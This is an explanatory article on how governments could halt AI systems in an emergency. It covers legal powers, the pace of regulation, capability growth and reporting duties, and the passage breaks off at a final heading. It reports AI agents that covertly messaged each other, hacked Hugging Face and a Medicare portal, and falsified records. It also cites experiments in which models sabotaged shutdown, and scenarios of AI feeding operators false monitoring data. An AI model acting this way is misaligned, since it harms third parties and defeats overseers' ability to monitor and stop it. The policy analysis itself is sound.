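# Emergency government intervention in AI: who can order a halt, under what powers, and how fast

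## What a top-level intervention in AI is

A top-level intervention in artificial intelligence is an order by which a president, a prime minister or an official acting for one makes a particular company or facility stop something it is doing with an AI system. Published research on who could give such an order in the United States, and whether it would come in time, is discouraging. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the crudest method, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

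A top-level intervention is addressed to a named party and takes effect immediately. The US Commerce Department, for instance, can notify a single company by letter that a stated activity now needs an export licence. Such a letter skips the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and collects comments on it (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In ordinary regulation, a legislature or agency writes a rule in advance for everyone who fits its description. California, for example, gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

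An order may still depend on an earlier rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large developers to keep a working way to stop their systems. The department could then order a developer to use it in a particular case. Without the earlier rule, a company might have no way to obey the order.

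Governments can also make requests instead of giving orders. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that the company complied under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. The power to give a binding order matters because a company can legally refuse a request.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that fit this description change as AI improves, so a law needs a test that an official can apply. The Kill Switch Act uses financial thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It covers an operator that offers the system to others only if the operator earned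 at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Accountants can check both figures, but neither measures what the model can do.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. It lasts weeks or months and needs a compute cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that usually sits in one data centre. Rozenshtein explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, and it takes far less hardware than training.

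Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a dangerous model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that containing a catastrophically dangerous model would mean restricting the hardware able to run it, which is much harder than preventing its training. A model that can do AI research adds to the problem because it could rapidly advance algorithms through inference alone. The paper also cautions that the sharp line between training and inference is a feature of current methods and may blur.

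Many recent systems are agents, in which a model works through a program with access to tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. When told to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends it. Perez builds much of his argument on this separation. The program is conventional software, so whoever controls it can revoke its password, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. But the model, the tools, the cloud service and the customer may all belong to different organisations, and stopping the activity at one point can leave it running at another.

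Loss of control means that human oversight no longer restrains what an AI system does. Colgan and colleagues, who take their definition from the research institute RAND, distinguish it from misuse by a person and from ordinary malfunction. The government can order the owner of a misused or malfunctioning system to act, but the owner of a system beyond control may be unable to stop it or may not know that anything is wrong.

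The experiments that Perez reviews give very different figures for how often AI models resist being shut down. In one set of more than 100,000 trials, some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. Perez concludes that models can resist shutdown, and that nobody yet knows how often they do so outside the laboratory.

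### What a government could order

The mildest order would delay a release. It would not interrupt anything customers already use, and would mainly affect the developer, which would lose sales and time. The developer could still run the model internally. A delay would have done nothing about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that incident involved a model that, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI had not released.

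An order to withdraw a model from customers reaches further, though its breadth can vary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer might stop inference altogether, cut off users' access, or suspend a single account or suspicious pattern of use. Complete withdrawal interrupts whatever customers have built on the model. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a warning from Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio that this could disrupt business workflows overnight, and adds that smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single supplier's models.

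An order can also harm people the government did not intend to affect. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the developer Anthropic, hurt the people who defend computer networks. The order also cut off users in Britain without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. However, a withdrawn model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so the company can restore the service when the government allows it.

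Stopping a training run interrupts the next model without affecting current products. It can prevent a dangerous model from existing only if the order comes early enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference or post-training, the further adjustment of a model after its main training run. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, the focus shifts towards restricting inference. They also stress that authorities must know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers, but chips that report their own location don't yet have a working prototype.

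Closing a data centre is the least selective of these orders because it interrupts everything in the building, including the work of customers unconnected to the danger. According to Mondaq, third parties own the data centres that host nearly all AI systems, so the order might go to a firm that neither built the model nor uses it. Closing one data centre may also not be enough. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems run across many data centres around the world, with backups meant to keep work going through an outage.

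A government would usually have options short of closing a whole site. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that an order about hardware can be as narrow as disconnecting one chip. They want officials to fit the halt to the incident. Blocking an internet address or a customer's access may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, from several companies.

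Even a well-aimed halt cannot recall what an AI system has already sent out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other people and machines may have acted on the system's output by the time it stops, and the wider process may continue without it.

### Five steps from warning to halt

Whatever the order says, an intervention goes through the same five steps.

1. Learning of the danger. Officials have to hear that something is wrong, perhaps from the developer, perhaps from a victim. Reporting deadlines set the outer limit where no faster channel exists, and an expert panel advising California's governor wants the state's 15 days cut to 48 hours, CalMatters reports.

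2. Deciding. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence justifies a halt. Perez finds two disputes inside this step: how much evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts when the developer and the government read the same facts differently.

3. Finding a legal power. Lawyers have to identify a law that permits the order. Mondaq calls the existing grounds for shutting down technology "muddled and fragmented".

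4. Carrying out the order. Officials have to establish where the activity is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that somebody must then verify that the halt worked.

5. Reviewing or ending it. A court may examine whether the order was lawful, and somebody has to say when the system may run again. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

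The delays of the first four steps add up. Suppose a developer takes the full 15 days to report an incident, officials spend a day deciding and another finding a legal basis, and the data centre's operator then complies within an hour. The halt comes after about 17 days, and a faster off switch would have saved less than an hour. Review, the fifth step, adds no delay if it comes after the halt, but it affects how long the halt lasts and how much harm a mistaken one does.

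Preparation, such as a tested shutdown procedure or a list of whom to call, can shorten the sequence, but a capable AI system might lengthen it. Colgan and colleagues describe how such a system could feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong, or persuade and deceive the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. These are scenarios rather than recorded cases, but they mean that a government cannot assume the delays are independent or accidental.

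Perez's study offers some evidence of which step fails in practice. Two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 incidents of harm from a public database, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority to intervene, although someone could have done so. Cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. The figures are at best a rough guide to what would happen in a national emergency, because the incidents were very different from one and language models classified them.

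### Standing and emergency powers

How long the third step takes depends a good deal on the kind of power available. An official can use a standing power at any time without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department's export-control letter is the nearest existing example for AI. An emergency power becomes available only after a formal finding or declaration, and its trigger is the legally required event or finding.

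Perez notes that South Korean law already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, though only at an agency's request. The British and Californian versions are still proposals. In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel has put forward an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in a national emergency. The news site TechRound reports that the power would be triggered by a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. California's panel has proposed a power with a similar threshold. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control.

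A standing power is faster to use than one that requires a trigger, but it is also easier to misuse. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis for the June order was plausible, but he called the letter "standardless" because there was no published test for what would justify such an order. A trigger provides that test, but the government must then prove the emergency while it is still unfolding. To reduce that burden, California's draft would let an order take effect immediately and have a court review it afterwards.

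All this was largely theoretical until the summer of 2026. The June order was the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Perez notes that neither the withdrawal of the models nor the end of the break-in rested on a law written for AI. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act. It was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reports.

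## Why ordinary regulation takes years

Four months in committee is a normal pace for a bill. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, a pattern that scholars of technology and law call the pacing problem.

Regulation takes years partly because of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Chatbots fit this description fairly well. A legislature could have restricted them in 2021 with almost no disruption, since hardly anyone used one, but it had little reason to. By 2026 it had plenty of reasons, but a halt would have interrupted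 businesses that depended on chatbots.

Collingridge's dilemma explains why lawmakers start late. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written with several co-authors that regulation is also slow once it begins, because legislatures deadlock, agencies are slowed by their own procedures, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies are governed by rules written for older ones, and others have no rules at all.

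### From a problem to a rule in force

In the European Union, the Commission drafts a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each draft amendments, then negotiate a common text. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same bill, and the president must normally sign it.

Statutes often leave out the details. A statute may require human oversight of an AI system, for example, without specifying what that means for a particular product. The EU relies on committees of technical experts to write standards that supply these details. US agencies often write them themselves. An agency must publish a draft, collect comments and respond to the important objections before it issues a final rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, at least another 30 days must normally pass before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip these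 steps if it has good cause, such as an emergency, but a court may later decide that the cause was not good enough.

Companies then usually get a transition period, because redesigning and retesting a product such as a medical device takes time. Opponents of the rule can also sue, and a judge may suspend it while the case goes on. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That has made it harder for US agencies to win in court, and riskier for them to stretch an old law to cover AI.

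Most of these steps can't begin until the previous one has finished. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act tomorrow, the Department of Homeland Security would still have to write the rules on what kind of off switch developers must build.

### The EU AI Act as an example

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants.

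ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, on 30 November 2022, and fitted this scheme badly. The same model could write a poem, rank job applicants or help with a cyberattack, so officials could not classify it by a single purpose. The national governments agreed on their version of the law six days after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its version, which added duties for the makers of such models, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The final law has a chapter on general-purpose models that the original draft lacked.

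The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley. Makers of general-purpose models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them or restrict their models until 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the Act, gained their enforcement powers on the same day. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that, in practice, enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority.

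| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models begins | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties begin for standalone systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties begin for AI built into products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

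The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes as the first formal amendments to the Act. The Commission published the wider package containing it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission published the package. That is quick for an EU law, but the legislators had to finish before the deadline they wanted to move, which was only six days later.

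The EU postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by sixteen months and those for AI built into products by twelve. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the standalone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. The postponed duties include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, which under the Act includes a way for a person to interrupt the system.

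Data Protection Report explains that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply. Without the delay, companies' legal duties would have applied before anyone had settled what compliance involved.

The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Although hardly anyone would defend such systems, the bans take effect on 2 December 2026, four months after the amendments entered into force, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

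### How far AI moved in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

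To calculate a horizon, METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on many of the tasks, estimates the length of the rest, and has each model attempt every task several times. Then it fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. When the two are equal, the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

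METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times as long, or roughly eight doublings in three years. The European Parliament voted for its version of the AI Act three months after GPT-4's release. By the time the Commission could enforce the finished law against such models, the best of them could handle tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could, by this measure.

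The ratio of 270 is imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, which alone would put the ratio anywhere between about 140 and 600. Measurements at the top of the scale are even less certain, and METR marks all those above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks because it has so few long ones. Of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

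METR also corrected an error in its method on 3 March 2026. A penalty term in the curve-fitting had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The GPT-4 figure predates this correction, while the Mythos Preview figure came after it. Since the penalty tended to lower weak models' horizons, correcting the GPT-4 figure would probably raise it slightly and make the ratio slightly smaller.

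The same post shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

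Equal multiples on METR's scale may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, the first ninefold or so of the growth since GPT-4 was easier to achieve than the remaining thirtyfold.

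For a comparison with lawmaking, the growth rate matters more than any single score, and it seems more reliable. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

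The more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research to calculate that AI models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are more than thirty times as long. Naam also argues that the length of real-world tasks that models can complete at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict.

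OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed at only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so the longest tasks of this kind that they can complete half the time probably take no more than a few hours. But the success rate doubled from 23% between March and October 2026, which is less time than the EU took to postpone a deadline.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgment than on coding. For example, METR staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace researchers, but it is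 less reassuring about emergencies, because breaking into a computer network is largely a technical job and an attacker can usually tell whether it has worked.

The conclusion about law holds even if METR overestimates the pace. If the true doubling time were a year, nearly three times METR's estimate, the horizon would still have grown almost fortyfold in the five years and three months between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement against general-purpose models. The comparison is less relevant to the postponed high-risk duties. Those mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where the danger depends more on how an employer or bank uses the system than on how long a programming task it can finish.

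### Whether the law has to lag

Legislators chose some of the delay. Nearly two-fifths of those five years and three months was transition time that they wrote into the AI Act. They could have allowed less, though that would have made compliance harder for companies. Legislatures can also hurry when they are frightened enough. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to royal assent in six days in March 2020, though Parliament had by then watched the virus spread through other countries for weeks. Six days is very fast for a statute, but slow if an AI agent is breaking into other people's computers.

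A government doesn't always need a new law. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the message, and a company that sells a dangerous product can owe its victims compensation whatever software the product contains. Lawmakers can also write statutes to be flexible. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses laws that set broad aims and leave the methods open, so that they need less rewriting as the technology changes.

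General law of this kind works well for familiar harms with an identifiable culprit, but less well when an AI agent does something no person intended, because many crimes require intent. It also applies mostly after the event, through punishment or compensation. A US court can move faster by issuing a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But somebody first has to bring a case, name a defendant, and show a claim likely to succeed and the prospect of irreparable harm. A company under attack from an agent of unknown origin may be unable to name a defendant.

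The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is the best evidence for relying on existing law, because it rested on export controls. Fraud law and product liability apply to AI just as readily, but neither lets an official halt a model by letter.

The American Academy of Actuaries, a US professional body, defends the delay itself. It argues that regulators need time to find out what a technology does, and that a rule written too early may be too strict, too lax or aimed at something that soon falls out of use. The history of the AI Act partly supports this. If the EU had finished the law in the autumn of 2022, it would have had a detailed scheme for classifying AI by purpose just before models with no fixed purpose arrived. Postponing the high-risk duties has a similar justification, because the standards for them were missing.

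This is a good argument for patience with detailed, permanent rules, which are hard to undo. It is a much weaker argument against giving officials the power to halt a system for a few days. They can lift a temporary halt once they know more, and they may need it because they don't yet understand what is going wrong.

Legislatures can also delegate updates to a faster body. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it lets the Commission change that threshold without the full legislative process. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. This is much faster than three years and suits a number that needs occasional adjustment, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

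Marchant prefers soft law, meaning codes of conduct, voluntary standards and similar commitments that no court enforces directly. Companies and governments can agree on these or revise them in weeks. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant admits that soft law has many faults and calls it perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 shows that an informal arrangement can work, but a company that is sure its model is safe, or that fears losing customers to a competitor, might refuse.

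A legislature could also set goals and let independent experts check whether companies meet them. The experts could update their tests whenever the models change, without anyone amending a statute. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits are taking shape slowly, and so far outside evaluators get only the access that company policy allows. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

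A law could guarantee access, but testing would still take time. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks down and people have to check whether the model cheated. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice trouble much sooner. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees much the same access to its premises and researchers as its own staff have. But if one of them saw a model slip out of control, that person could only warn Anthropic's managers or call someone in government.

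## How a government learns of an AI emergency and when it should act

A tester's phone call is one of several ways a warning can reach officials. The developer is usually best placed to give one because it keeps records of what its models do, including models unknown outside the company. But it may have the most to lose from reporting, and it can only watch the systems it runs. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs.

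In a case like that, the first warning might well come from a victim, who can see the damage but may not know that an AI system caused it, or whose system it was.

Employees may report a problem when their company doesn't. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

Intelligence services might detect an attack that no company has reported, particularly one from abroad. They could also test models themselves. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wants developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. That would let the agency examine new products, but not internal prototypes such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face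 break-in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. On the same day, 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report with a detailed chronology.

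| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and disconnect it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
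| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

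Four days after the attack ended, OpenAI was still asking about it as a possible victim. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the chronology that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further when he sued the company on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker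 response.

The decision of 27 June is the easier one to defend, because staff traced the alert to a hacking test, where some suspicious activity is normal. The mistake is more understandable if many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, because agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. Staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents were working together, so they could not have told a government about it.

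OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the company knew what to look for. METR did not examine how the company had handled the alerts. For the alert to help, staff would also have had to take it more seriously than they took the one on 27 June.

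A government halt order on 20 July would have come a week too late to protect Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies compared notes. But the order could still have limited what happened next. On 19 July agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI did not stop all training and inference of the prototype until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same model family.

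Officials would also have had to work from an account that later changed. In July, OpenAI said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. In August, METR concluded that they seemed to have focused mainly on how the test was scored. Its investigators had much better evidence by then, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it. METR now wants independent investigations to become normal after such incidents. The Decoder reports that narrower initial inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

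The White House was following the matter by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. That day, an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure.

### The Medicare breach

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, but the victim in the Australian case learned of its breach from the company whose agent had caused it.

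In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released.

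| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

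The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from then to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days instead of 83.

For up to 54 of the 92 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. The Australian government accounted for the last nine days. OpenAI had sent its message at 2.42 am to an address for public reports of security weaknesses, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

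Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also accepted that Australia might never have found the breach without the email (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

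OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records and reporting what it found, but its delay was more than three times as long as the government's. Australia is now considering a legal duty to report such breaches, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it.

An earlier report could have let Services Australia fix the weakness before somebody with worse intentions found it. Officials would also have learned that the Hugging Face attack was not the only time OpenAI's agents had broken into someone else's computers. But an earlier report would not have stopped the intrusion, because the agent got into the portal within about an hour and OpenAI discovered this weeks later.

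### What companies have to report

California has the clearest reporting duty now in force. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

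Under the statute, both periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, although a California State Assembly summary of the bill counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, the 15 days would have started up to 54 days after the agent entered the portal.

The statute probably didn't cover a breach in which an agent read some health statistics. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's summary describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt.

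The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case might fit, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of their records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. However, the falsification was small in scale, and the statute exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report. If the duty did apply and the company discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended.

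The report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. State officials may forward the report to the governor or the federal government but don't have to, and it is of little use to a president if it stays with a state emergency office.

Large developers must also send California quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). These summaries might alert officials to a growing problem but not to an attack in progress. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers under the law, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one.

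New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, they should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. These duties apply when a developer sells or supplies a model in the EU, so it is unclear how far they cover an unreleased prototype. California's law is better on this point because it expressly requires information about internal use.

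Shorter deadlines, such as the 48 hours proposed in California, would help only once a company knows what has happened. OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of discovering it, so no deadline under discussion would have sped up disclosure much. Missed alerts in the weeks before the discovery caused a much longer delay.

### What RAND found before the incidents

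Somani, Friedman and colleagues described several of these weaknesses almost a year before the Hugging Face attack. Their RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), examines how governments and developers would detect a loss of control, raise the alarm and contain the system.

They found no agreement about which abilities make a loss of control likely or which warning signs matter most. Governments depend largely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can download and change them without the original developer knowing.

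The study's most useful finding is that developers' safety policies had no consistent approach to deciding when an incident becomes an emergency, and nobody had set a clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. OpenAI's chronology illustrates the problem. Its on-call staff had an alert and an explanation for it, and they let the test continue. After the attack, the company started to write down which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards and who may order a halt.

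Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough to contain an AI system, especially if it has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The Hugging Face case partly supports this warning. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls, but Hugging Face's security team stopped them.

Most of the recommendations follow from the gaps. Governments should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and consider requiring incident reports. They should also give developers' employees a protected way to contact officials. Developers should write and practise procedures for raising the alarm, and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

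California has since adopted mandatory reporting and whistleblower protections. The recommendation on shared criteria is harder to carry out. Officials should hear about a loss of control, but it is difficult to say which of the alerts between May and July should have counted as one.

### Acting on weak evidence

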